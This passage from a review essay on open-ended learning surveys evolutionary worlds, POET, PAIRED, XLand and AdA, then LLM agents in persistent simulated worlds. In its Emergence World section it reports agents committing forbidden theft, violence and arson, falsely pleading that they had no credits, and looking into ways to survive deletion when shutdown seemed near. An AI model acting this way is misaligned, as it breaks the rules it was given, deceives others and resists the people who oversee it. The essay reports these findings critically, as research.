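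When the map started with more biomass, more populations discovered mining and fewer died out. A richer world also supports more agents, which produce more mutations. As in AgarCL, scarcity reduced the chance of discovering a better strategy. The initial number of agents had little effect, because populations that began with 128 or 8,192 agents reached similar sizes within 50,000 steps.

### Sight and predation

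On an ocean map, Bejjani and colleagues compared blind agents with agents that could see a 7 by 7 block of cells. On the 512 by 512 grid, the seeing populations averaged about 16,300 agents and the blind ones about 7,300. Seeing agents spent 53 percent of their actions eating and 26 percent moving, while blind agents spent 40 percent eating and 42 percent moving. The seeing agents had evidently evolved to use sight to find food.

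The evidence for skilled predation is weaker. An attack kills every agent in a 3 by 3 block, and the attacker can then eat what they drop. Sighted agents attacked less often than blind ones but killed about twice as many agents per attack (0.75 against 0.38). On the 128 by 128 grid, though, three of the four blind populations had a higher kill rate than any sighted population. Blind agents sometimes gather in dense clusters, where an unaimed attack can hit several neighbours.

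Halving the damage, so that one attack no longer killed, made attacks much rarer and let the population grow. Attacking seems to have spread only when it helped agents reproduce.

### Restraint without a reward

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) removes the rewards and the resets from the shared-resource game of Perolat and colleagues. Food still grows faster near other food. An agent reproduces if it keeps its energy above a threshold for long enough, and dies if its energy falls too low. Each agent's network has a memory, so the agent can adapt during its life without any change to the network's weights.

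At first, food was plentiful and agents travelled widely. After about 200,000 steps, food had become scarcer and more agents began to stay beside a patch of food, eating only occasionally while it spread. The two strategies then coexisted.

To study this restraint, Hamon and colleagues placed 50 evolved agents alone in small test worlds. Nine of them ate less readily when food was abundant than when it was scarce. Food could not regrow there, so holding back gained them nothing. They had apparently brought the habit from the world where they evolved. When agents in the test worlds could reproduce, average consumption rose as neighbours appeared, then slowed again.

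This is close to the example of an animal that leaves berries on a bush. The behavior may have evolved because offspring appear next to their parents, so the food an agent spares often feeds its own family. Hamon and colleagues raise this idea but leave testing it to future experiments.

They also argue that the cycles of growth and overconsumption behind this restraint could not appear in ordinary training with resets. That may be true of the cycles, but agents can learn restraint in a world that resets. Perolat and colleagues' lone agent learned to harvest sustainably from rewards in games of 1,000 steps. The evolved restraint was also fragile, since three of the five populations collapsed after several generations.

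### Programmable robots in JaxLife

Mining and foraging are fairly simple behaviours, perhaps because these worlds offer little else to do. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) gives evolving agents more options by adding robots that the agents can program by sending them messages. The robots can move, push agents and make land more fertile. They use no energy and act several times for each action an agent takes.

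Lu and colleagues proved that these robots could carry out any computation in an infinitely large world. They did this by arranging a row of robots to run Rule 110, a simple pattern-generating rule that mathematicians already knew could do so. They also programmed robots by hand to patrol, carry agents and fertilise large areas.

The evolved agents did much less. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents formed diagonal strips of productive land and travelled along them, while robots there helped keep the land fertile. Energy use rose sharply, then fell when the strips collapsed. With 256 agents, energy use went through larger booms and busts as the agents exhausted their main source of food.

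In the smaller populations, agents' actions gradually became more sensitive to messages, while with 256 agents, sensitivity stayed near zero. The increase is only weak evidence of communication, because an agent can react to a message that carries no useful information.

JaxLife shows that agents can achieve far less than their world makes possible. The runs were short, at 65,536 steps on one graphics processor, so longer ones might produce more. But making complex machines possible was not enough for them to evolve, because each step towards one also has to help an agent reproduce, or at least not make reproduction less likely.

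### Proposed conditions for open-ended evolution

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four things that evolution needs if it is to keep producing novelty:

- **A minimal criterion.** Individuals must do something nontrivial before they can reproduce. Nobody ranks those that succeed.
- **New opportunities.** New individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before trees.
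- **Choice.** Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
- **Room to grow.** Nothing in the way the system represents individuals should limit how large or complex they can become.

Soros and Stanley do not claim that these conditions are sufficient. They argue for a minimal criterion on the grounds that nobody knows in advance which inventions will lead to others. A fitness score would discard individuals that look inferior now but whose descendants might have developed something new, while a minimal criterion removes only those that cannot do the basic task.

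They built a world called Chromaria to test the idea. Its creatures are coloured shapes that move around looking for a place to plant themselves. Each gets one attempt, which succeeds if the colours of the ground roughly match its own. Every successful creature eventually reproduces, and its body stays in the world for good. Later creatures can plant on that body if their colours match it, so each new colour pattern creates new places to plant.

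In the first experiment, Soros and Stanley removed these new opportunities by preventing creatures from sensing one another. They ran ten normal worlds and ten altered ones for 50,000 reproductions each. Creatures spread into new areas and colours in all of the normal worlds and none of the altered ones. In one set of worlds, a measure of variety in the creatures' paths averaged 1,273 in normal runs and 380 in altered ones.

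This is also indirect evidence for persistence. A creature that cannot sense earlier bodies perceives the world much as if someone had reset it before every birth. However, the measure somewhat favours the normal worlds, because creatures with more places to plant will naturally take more varied paths.

In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) then varied how closely a creature's colours had to match the ground. They followed each world for 350,000 reproductions and counted how many of 216 colour categories its creatures had filled.

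| Match required | Colour categories filled | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 51 | The world barely changed |
| 87.5 percent | 178.5 | Colours and behaviour kept changing |
| 75 percent | 216 | Behaviour was the most varied |
| No criterion | 216 | Creatures lost the ability to plant, and the world stopped changing |

Without a criterion, even creatures that never tried to plant had offspring. Mutations that damaged the ability to plant therefore carried no penalty, and in all ten runs they built up until no creature still tried to plant.

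This experiment comes closest, of those described so far, to removing stakes from evolution. When failure no longer affected a lineage, its skills decayed. The strictest criterion also held evolution back, because it rejected almost anything unlike the first creature. So evolution needed stakes, but higher stakes were not always better. The stakes did not have to include death in the usual sense, since creatures in Chromaria never starve and the successful ones stop moving.

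These two papers did not test whether evolution also needs choice and room to grow. In a later dissertation, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros (2018) wrote that the field still lacked an empirically validated theory of what open-ended evolution requires.

The beach world meets some of these standards. It had a minimal criterion, because agents had to gather enough biomass to reproduce. Deaths on land created a new opportunity, and agents chose where to go. But the world falls short because every agent had the same body, the same few actions and a network of fixed size. If Soros and Stanley are right, evolution there was bound to level off.

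### Survival compared with reward

Learning from reward should usually need less experience than evolution, because a reward learner can learn from the result of each action. Evolution changes thousands of weights at random, and its only feedback is how many offspring an agent leaves. Evolution also has no protection against extinction, which wipes out everything a population has learned.

Selection by survival has advantages too. Nobody has to write a reward, so agents cannot exploit a badly written one, though they can still exploit flaws in the simulator. Selection also has no discount factor. An agent trained on reward with a discount factor of 0.99 has little reason to protect food it won't eat for another 500 steps, but a lineage benefits whenever its descendants eat the food, even if the agent that spared it is dead.

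Evolution can also take little computation, because the computer never has to calculate how to adjust the weights. Bejjani and colleagues' largest beach runs took about 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor. On the largest ocean map, around 65,000 agents each made about 40 decisions per second, or about 2.6 million per second in total. Hamon and colleagues ran a million steps with thousands of agents in about 20 minutes. Chromaria, an older program, took five to seven days per run in the 2016 experiments.

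Mining didn't take an enormous amount of experience either. On the 256 by 256 map, it began after 50,000 to 145,000 steps in populations that typically peaked at about 3,800 agents. That suggests roughly half a billion decisions at most, compared with the 3 billion steps used to train the ForageWorld agents. The ForageWorld agents learned something harder, though, since they had to remember where they had found food in a new arena. A fair test would run both methods in the same world, which Wang and colleagues' simulator would allow because it separates the world's rules from the method that produces and updates policies.

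Both approaches have levelled off so far. Hide-and-seek agents developed no new strategies after six stages, and AgarCL agents got worse with further training. On the largest beach, biomass built up again after the first miners had cleared it. The population adapted to this change, which it had caused, by evolving mining a second time rather than finding a new strategy.

Chromaria kept changing for longer, but more variety did not always mean more skill. As the ground became more colourful under the moderate criterion, some creatures stopped using colour to find their way and instead moved in a smooth arc, planting when they faced a particular direction. An older world called Geb has passed a statistical test for unbounded evolution based on how long genes persist. But researchers dispute whether a persistent gene is necessarily useful, and Soros and Stanley point out that nobody considers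 any artificial world as inventive as nature.

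## Environments that generate new tasks, from POET to XLand

In Chromaria, the bodies of earlier creatures gave later ones new places to plant, so the population created its own opportunities. A training program can instead create them by generating new tasks as its agents master the old ones. Each task can then be short and reset after every attempt, because the variety comes from the new tasks.

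### Walkers and obstacle courses in POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* with a simulated two-legged walker. It has motors at its hips and knees, and ten range sensors that detect the terrain. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. An attempt ends when the walker falls or reaches the finish line, or after 2,000 steps. A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points.

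A few numbers describe each course, such as the width of its gaps, the height of its stumps and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats four operations:

1. It copies a course whose walker scores at least 200 and randomly changes some of the numbers, for example by widening the gaps.
2. It tries out a walker on the new course and discards the course if the walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to courses unlike those it already has.
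3. It trains a separate walker on each course. The training method tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network, then shifts the weights towards the versions that scored well.
4. From time to time, it tries every walker on all the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

POET keeps up to 20 courses at once and drops the oldest to make room.

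The second step filters courses by a minimal criterion, like the one for planting in Chromaria, but adds an upper limit. An earlier system that evolved mazes kept a maze only if some existing agent could solve it. POET also keeps courses that no walker can finish yet, if some walker does well enough to suggest that it could learn to.

### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three courses that POET had created and solved, using the same learning method. One course had wide gaps, one had rugged ground and one had high stumps. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on the gaps, 39.6 on the rugged ground and 13.6 on the stumps, far below the required 230. These walkers moved forward and then froze in front of a difficult obstacle, because a fall carried a 100-point penalty.

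This is a clear case of stakes discouraging exploration. If the rest of the course is worth 200 points to a walker that clears the gap, jumping is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than a third of the time, and a beginner facing a wide gap will almost always fall. POET kept the same penalty for falling but started its walkers on easier ground, where their attempts were more likely to succeed.

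Wang and colleagues tested whether an ordinary curriculum could also solve the courses POET had solved. They started walkers on flat ground and made the obstacles harder, step by step, until they matched one of those courses. This often worked for the easier targets but fell well short on courses that combined two or three kinds of severe obstacle, such as gaps twice as wide as those in the standard version of the task.

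POET's advantage seems to have come from the transfers. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this upright walker back to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

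The comparisons favour POET in two ways, though. The researchers chose the targets from courses POET had already solved, and POET is not guaranteed to solve a course that someone picks in advance. They also gave the curriculum only as much training as POET had spent on the direct ancestors of each course, which excludes the training POET spent on all the other courses. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

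### Why difficulty is the wrong reward

POET relies on score limits that its designers set by hand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, instead trained a neural network, called the adversary, to design the tasks. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and the walls. If it were rewarded whenever the agent failed, it could maximize its reward by walling in the goal completely, but no agent could solve such a maze or learn anything from it.

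Dennis and colleagues therefore reward the adversary for the agent's regret, which is the best achievable return in a maze minus the return the agent gets.

| Maze | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Winding corridor | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Walled-in goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary trained to minimize the agent's score walls off the goal, whereas one trained to maximize regret builds a winding corridor, where the agent has the most to learn. Once the agent can handle corridors, its regret there falls, and the adversary has to build a different kind of environment to keep regret high.

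Nobody knows the best achievable return in a newly built maze, so the method, called PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. Both agents attempt the maze several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the first agent's average return. The adversary and the antagonist are trained to raise this estimate, while the first agent is trained to lower it. Since faster solutions earn more, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the first agent can't.

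Minimising regret also produces less cautious policies than preparing for the worst case. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, policy A scores 0 in two possible worlds, while policy B scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. A has the better worst case, but it falls 100 points short of the best achievable score in the first world, while B falls only 1 point short in the second. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours B. The walkers that froze in front of gaps behaved much like policy A.

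In mazes that people had designed to be hard, PAIRED agents did clearly better than agents trained in other ways, but still failed most of the time. In one maze, they reached the goal in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained against an adversary rewarded when they failed and none for agents trained on random layouts. In another, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the others in none.

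One weakness is that the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If a solvable maze defeats both agents, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building it. Dennis and colleagues prove that the first agent achieves the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the antagonist and adversary respond to it as well as possible, but training may never reach one.

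### One agent for many games in XLand

POET trains a specialist for each course. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) instead wanted one agent that could play games it had never seen. Their world, XLand, is a 3D space with ramps, movable objects and up to three players. A task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and policies for the other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere, or to see the opponent while standing on an orange floor.

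The agent sees the world in first person and receives a description of its own goal. It earns a point for every step in which the goal is met, but cannot observe the points. Each game lasts 900 steps, about two minutes, before the world resets.

XLand allows more than 10¹⁶ landscapes on a 9 by 9 map and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. The agents trained on about 700,000 of these games, at roughly 50,000 steps per second for each agent. Most random tasks would have been too easy or too hard, so the training program first had the agent and a policy that acts at random play each candidate task ten times. It kept the task if three conditions held:

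- The random policy did badly.
- The agent reliably did better than the random policy.
- The agent rarely scored high.

The exact thresholds also changed during training. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once, and when one was clearly better than another, they replaced the weaker with a copy of the stronger and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. They repeated the whole process for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

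Agents early in training had a problem similar to that of the frozen walkers. If an agent's goal was already met, moving an object could only lose the agent points. To encourage agents to interact with objects, the researchers rewarded the first two generations for meeting a goal, then for undoing it, then for meeting it again, without resetting the world in between. Without either this reward or the task filter, agents learned nothing useful. In a later experiment, removing the filter cut a measure of performance on the agent's weaker tasks by about 65 percent.

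### What the XLand agents could do

The final agent scored at least one point in 95 percent of the test tasks. The researchers found that the remaining tasks were impossible even for people. Some required making an unwilling opponent pick something up, and in one the target object appeared out of reach. But one point out of a possible 900 is a low standard. On 42 tasks the researchers wrote by hand, the agent averaged 585 points, or 65 percent of the maximum.

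Some of its behaviour was inventive. In one test, the agent had to reach an object on a higher floor with no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge of the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up it. In another test, it had to put a purple cube near two other cubes while keeping those two apart. It moved the cubes around for about 50 seconds until it happened on a correct arrangement, then stopped.

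Stooke and colleagues caution that the agent might throw objects out of a general habit of moving things around when it doesn't know what to do. It seems to have recognised success more reliably than it planned how to achieve it. That is still a useful general skill, and Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents showed no sign of anything like it when given new tasks.

Its strategy was weaker in a game based on rock-paper-scissors, where each sphere's colour determined which other colour it could beat. Against an opponent that always went for the yellow sphere, the agent learned to steal that sphere, but it did not deliberately seek the purple one, which would have beaten yellow.

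### Learning within a few attempts

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained AdA (Adaptive Agent) in a richer version of XLand, with added rules that work like simple chemistry. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The agent often can't see these rules, so it has to discover them by experiment.

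During training, AdA gets one to six attempts at each task. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, then the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. Its network weights stay fixed during these attempts, so it can improve only by remembering what happened earlier. Its memory resets when it moves to a new task.

The main single-agent version trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. To choose among them, the researchers kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. They estimated regret from errors in the agent's own predictions rather than with an antagonist, using only the last attempt, after the agent had had a chance to adapt. Agents trained this way did much better than agents given tasks at random.

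AdA improved with more attempts on over 80 percent of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, its scores rose about as fast as those of human players. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the speed of improvement is a better comparison than the scores. AdA typically tried different combinations of objects, found one that worked, and repeated it more efficiently.

People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't, probably because such situations were extremely rare in training. Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after 13 attempts. Training with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory let agents keep improving for more than 30 minutes.

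AdA is strong evidence that agents can learn to explore and adapt without a persistent world. Only its memory had to persist, and only for a few minutes. The resets may even have helped, since if AdA destroyed an object it needed while experimenting, it lost no more than the rest of that attempt. Its early attempts resemble the free-play period that Gwern proposed for Dactyl, although they also earn rewards. But AdA's tests had the same resets as its training, so they don't show how it would handle mistakes with lasting effects.

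### Worlds generated by neural networks

In XLand, people had to program the objects, physics and possible goals. Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, is a neural network that generates an interactive world from a written description, producing each new image in response to what the agent does. Such models could greatly expand the supply of tasks.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that trained in such worlds. It attempted tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and a model based on Google's Gemini scored the attempts. Training on these attempts raised its scores on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not trained, so some of what it learned carried over to different scenery. Any mistakes by the scoring model would also have affected what the agent learned.

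A world generated by a neural network is less persistent than a programmed one. XLand keeps a record of where every object is, whereas Genie 3 has to reproduce a place from what its network retains of earlier images. When Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, it said that worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that the visual memory reached back about one minute. That is long enough for a short search for an object, but an animal that spared a berry bush and returned an hour later might find no bush there, or a different one, so it could not learn that sparing bushes leaves food for later.

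### Two definitions of open-endedness

All these systems aim to be open-ended, which raises the question of how anyone would know if they succeeded. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* bases its answer on how well an observer can predict what a system produces. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended if two conditions hold:

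- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict.
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the earlier items makes each later item easier to predict.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from them and a far more knowledgeable alien might find nothing new. It also depends on how long the observer watches. The paper counts AdA as open-ended for about a month of training, after which its new abilities start to level off. It predicts that POET will level off once its walkers can solve every possible terrain.

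*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, from June 2026, objects that a system can keep producing new and learnable behaviour without getting any better at anything. Its own definition asks how much an agent needs to know to earn a given reward. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the smallest amount of information about the environment that is enough to choose an action with an expected reward of at least ρ:

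B(ρ) = minimum information about the environment needed to expect a reward of ρ or more

An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep increasing the bit-equivalent of its rewards in proportion to the time it spends there.

The paper applies this to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and gets a reward immediately. If a machine has 1,000 levers, identifying the best one takes at most about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000. This holds even if the best lever gives a billion points, so large rewards don't make the machine open-ended.

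Infinitely many levers are not enough either. If their payouts are unrelated, an agent that has pulled a million levers can do little better than remember which one was best, which takes about 20 bits. Pulling a million more adds only one bit, so the information that matters keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

The paper's example of an open-ended environment resembles an endless row of switches. Their values are unknown and average −1, but about one in six is positive. The agent can turn on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. It can always do better by finding another switch with a positive value, which requires new information each time. The environment remains open-ended even if a formula maps the rewards to between 0 and 1, so unbounded rewards are not necessary either.

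An open-ended environment doesn't guarantee open-ended learning. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, fails in this environment because it tries to turn on infinitely many switches. Limiting it to a fixed set of switches also fails, because it eventually runs out of things to learn, but a modified version succeeds.

Nothing the agent does changes the switches, and a bad choice doesn't affect later opportunities. Under this definition, then, an environment can be open-ended without lasting consequences or any danger of death, as long as the agent's knowledge persists and keeps growing. An agent with a fixed amount of memory can store only a limited number of bits, so it must eventually stop making this kind of progress, however rich its environment.

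Both definitions are hard to apply to a system like XLand. The first requires choosing an observer and a way to measure prediction errors, and the paper on the second develops it only for bandits. The second definition is closer to what people usually want from a training environment, since it counts only information that helps the agent do better.

### Why learning levels off

Earle and Togelius (2024) write in *Autoverse* that no system has achieved truly open-ended learning and that progress "generally stops at a rather low capability ceiling". They suggest two possible causes: the environments are too simple, and untrained agents find rewards too rarely to start learning.

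Bauer and colleagues found that their agent, AdA, did better when it trained on 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. Training on simple tasks could also limit the benefits of a larger network. New agents in XLand learned nothing without special help. A large version of AdA did worse than a small one when both started from scratch, but better when both first imitated a trained agent.

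Earle and Togelius tried to address both problems. In their system, Autoverse, evolution can change the rules of a grid game as well as its layout. In one possible game, pushing against a wall turns it into food. A search program finds good solutions to these games, and the agent imitates them before it starts reinforcement learning. Earle and Togelius report that this improved the agents' performance and generality.

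Their method of choosing games favoured those in which the search program took a long time to find the best solution, but most of the resulting games were chaotic, with much of the map changing at every step. Earle and Togelius suggest that chaos makes the search longer because the program rarely encounters the same situation twice. As with PAIRED's walled-in goals, a measure of difficulty had selected tasks for the wrong reason.

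The complaint that progress levels off seems right, but calling the final level low is less fair to AdA, which adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people. The level also rose when researchers provided more tasks, larger networks and longer memories. This suggests that progress stopped because the agents had learned most of what their worlds and networks allowed, rather than because their tasks were short. Generated worlds such as Genie 3's may raise the level again, but SIMA 2's gains on a set of new scenes don't show how much more it would improve with further training.

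## Language models in the persistent worlds of Emergence World and ASIWorld

The agents in the previous cases learned or evolved in their simulated worlds. Developers had already trained the language models in Emergence World and ASIWorld, first on huge amounts of text and then with rewards, and nothing that happens in either world changes their weights. Each agent is a fixed model plus a program that describes the situation to it, carries out the action it chooses and stores notes for later. These worlds can still bring out strategies that a model already has or can work out from its notes.

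This also changes what stakes mean. Agents don't accumulate rewards, so one that dies has no return to lose. It stops acting, and whether that prospect affects its choices depends on the model's earlier training and its instructions.

### Ten agents in a town

In *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues describe a simulated town with more than 40 locations, where ten agents live for 15 days without a reset. Each agent has a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and three kinds of lasting memory: a record of events, a diary and a list of its relationships. The agents can also read live news and propose new laws, which pass with 70 percent of the vote.

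Agents need energy and compute credits, the town's currency, to stay alive, and they have to act to earn them. An agent dies when its energy runs out or when the others vote to remove it. The agents have more than 120 tools, including ones for stealing credits, punching others and burning down buildings. The town's constitution, the agents' instructions and the tool descriptions all forbid these acts.

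The researchers ran five worlds that differed only in the models behind the agents. The crime counts below come from a blog post by Emergence AI, the company that built the *Emergence World* town.

| Model | Crimes | Alive at the end | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 58 proposals, with 98 percent of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | Crimes still rising at the end |
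| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 | Everyone dead in about four days |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | 0 of 10 | Everyone dead within seven days |
| All four models mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 | Crimes rose fast, then levelled off |

The GPT-5 Mini agents died because they failed to do what survival required. They faced the same threat of death as the other agents, so the threat alone was not enough to make a model look after itself.

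Differences in crime rates don't explain which worlds collapsed. Crimes made up a larger share of the Gemini agents' actions (5.3 percent) than of the Grok agents' (4.6 percent), yet every Gemini agent survived. Most of the crime also can't be explained by the need to survive. Of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues break down in the mixed world, only 24 were thefts, the crime that most obviously helps an agent stay alive, and the rest were violence and arson.

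Scarcity seems to have had a clearer effect on honesty. Some agents announced that they had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent them one, when the town's records showed that they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false pleas in the Claude world, more than in any other, although its agents had committed no crimes. The Grok agents made four, but they lived much shorter lives. The rate was about one false plea for every eight days of an agent's life in the Claude world, and at least one for every ten in the Grok world.

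### Claude agents among other models

Emergence AI draws its most prominent conclusion from the mixed world, where Claude agents did commit crimes. The company argues that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from other agents, and that safety is therefore a property of the whole population as well as of the model.

The evidence for this is thin. The two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. The Grok agents changed much more, with crime falling from 4.6 percent of their actions to 0.4 percent. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents. But elsewhere in the paper, they praise the two Claude agents for doing research together despite a "high-violation majority". The first description of the majority fits better, because two Gemini agents committed 91 percent of the crimes.

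According to the blog post, crime in the mixed world stopped rising when seven of the agents died. The levelling off may therefore not show restraint, which Akkil and colleagues mention as a possible explanation.

### How far to trust the results

The researchers ran each world "several times" but don't say how many. They report one run per world, which they call representative, and say the other runs showed the same general pattern with different figures. The blog post and the paper give different crime totals for the mixed world, 352 and 237, without explaining the difference. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is better. They note that they chose models partly for their low cost, so a company's best model might behave differently.

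Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the subject because, according to Verdict, it builds AI agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. Its blog post ends by calling for formally verified safety systems around such agents. Days after the release, an AI governance commentator writing as aigovernancelead pointed out in *Emergence World* that the company had designed the tools and incentives itself and that nobody independent had audited the results.

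Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Agentic Large Language Models*, that a small variation in one agent can change the course of an entire open-ended simulation. Among ten agents who remember each other's actions, one early punch could start a feud that lasts for days, so the ten agents in a world are not ten independent tests of a model.

The Grok agents committed 183 crimes in about four days, and the worlds had clearly diverged within the first week. Such early changes fit better with differences that already existed between the models, which the town then amplified, than with the explanation the project's researchers gave Live Science. In *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026), they said that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct traits.

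The company has since run a second version, with seven worlds and staged shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), relaying a Bloomberg report, agents in one scenario voted to kill another agent based on a false claim they had not checked. When agents thought humans might shut down the experiment, they looked into ways to survive deletion.

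### Fourteen models in ASIWorld

Emergence World gives its agents no overall goal, so it is hard to judge how well they did. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure progress directly in *ASIWorld*. Their world is an online survival game in which characters gather food, make equipment, build houses and explore dungeons. Possessions, buildings and injuries carry over from one activity to the next, so an agent that uses up its wood or enters a dungeon unprepared has to deal with the consequences later.

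Fourteen models each controlled one character in one new world for seven hours. All used Claude Code, a general programming tool, with the same instructions and no ready-made strategies. Agents could choose actions one at a time or write programs that kept playing while the model was idle. Each agent's score, out of 100, measures how much of the available content it completed.

| Model | Survival | Combat | Building | Crafting | Overall |
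|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 48.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.6 | 3.9 | 100.0 | 63.7 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.6 | 23.7 | 72.7 | 49.7 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.3 | 2.8 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 44.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 60.6 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 | 8.5 | 72.7 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 59.7 | 2.5 | 63.6 | 30.0 | 31.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
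| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 60.5 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 50.0 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 55.9 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 34.7 | 25.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 45.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 23.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 33.2 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 22.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.9 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.4 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 36.3 | 18.5 |

This was a single run, and the top five overall scores are within four points of each other, so their order means little. A building score of zero may also reflect a choice. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, built nothing but got further in the dungeons than any other agent. Because all the agents shared one world, each agent's score may have depended on what the others did, as in Neural MMO.

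### Where the agents stalled

Most agents could keep themselves alive. Eleven kept their food and energy from running out for at least 85 percent of the run, and every agent that starved recovered by finding food. Ten learned to sow, harvest and cook, but none cooked more than one kind of meal.

Tasks that needed long preparation were much harder. Only four agents got past the first dungeon floor, and only Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 defeated a boss. Twelve of the 14 agents filled at most two of their five equipment slots, so they entered dungeons poorly protected.

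Nine agents started a house and five finished all 37 pieces, but only three of those five added a lock. A lock takes two units of wood and one of stone, and the building guide describes it on the same page as the house. Lin and colleagues suggest that the other two stopped because the game's progress counter had reached 37 out of 37. In general, agents recovered when the game gave them an error message, but often missed steps that nothing prompted them to take. Even the recoveries could be clumsy. MiMo v2.6 Pro tried to build on invalid sites 468 times.

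The better agents made progress in bursts. They spent a long time reading guides and fixing their programs, then advanced quickly once a program worked. Gemini 4 Argon finished and locked its house with 1,935 actions in the whole run, while DeepSeek v4.1 Flash took 13,117 actions and built one piece. An agent's weights are fixed, but its programs last through the run, so they partly replace learning through weight updates.

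Agents barely cooperated. Two pairs formed dungeon parties, but neither pair entered a dungeon together. The only completed trade between agents was two pieces of cloth for one piece of wood. The agents had no free-text chat, which made coordination harder.

ASIWorld has strong persistence but fairly mild stakes. A character knocked down in a dungeon can go back in, and the damage it did to an enemy may remain, so an agent can wear down a boss over several failed attempts. Lin and colleagues therefore count beating a boss separately from getting out of a new expedition alive. They did not compare this world with one that resets, so the results show how well models cope with lasting consequences, but not whether those consequences changed the models' strategies.

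### Whether scarcity brings out self-preservation

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested stakes more directly by threatening agents' existence in a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for resources. The researchers never told the agents to survive, but did tell them that an agent dies when its energy runs out and that it can "attack and kill" others to take their energy.

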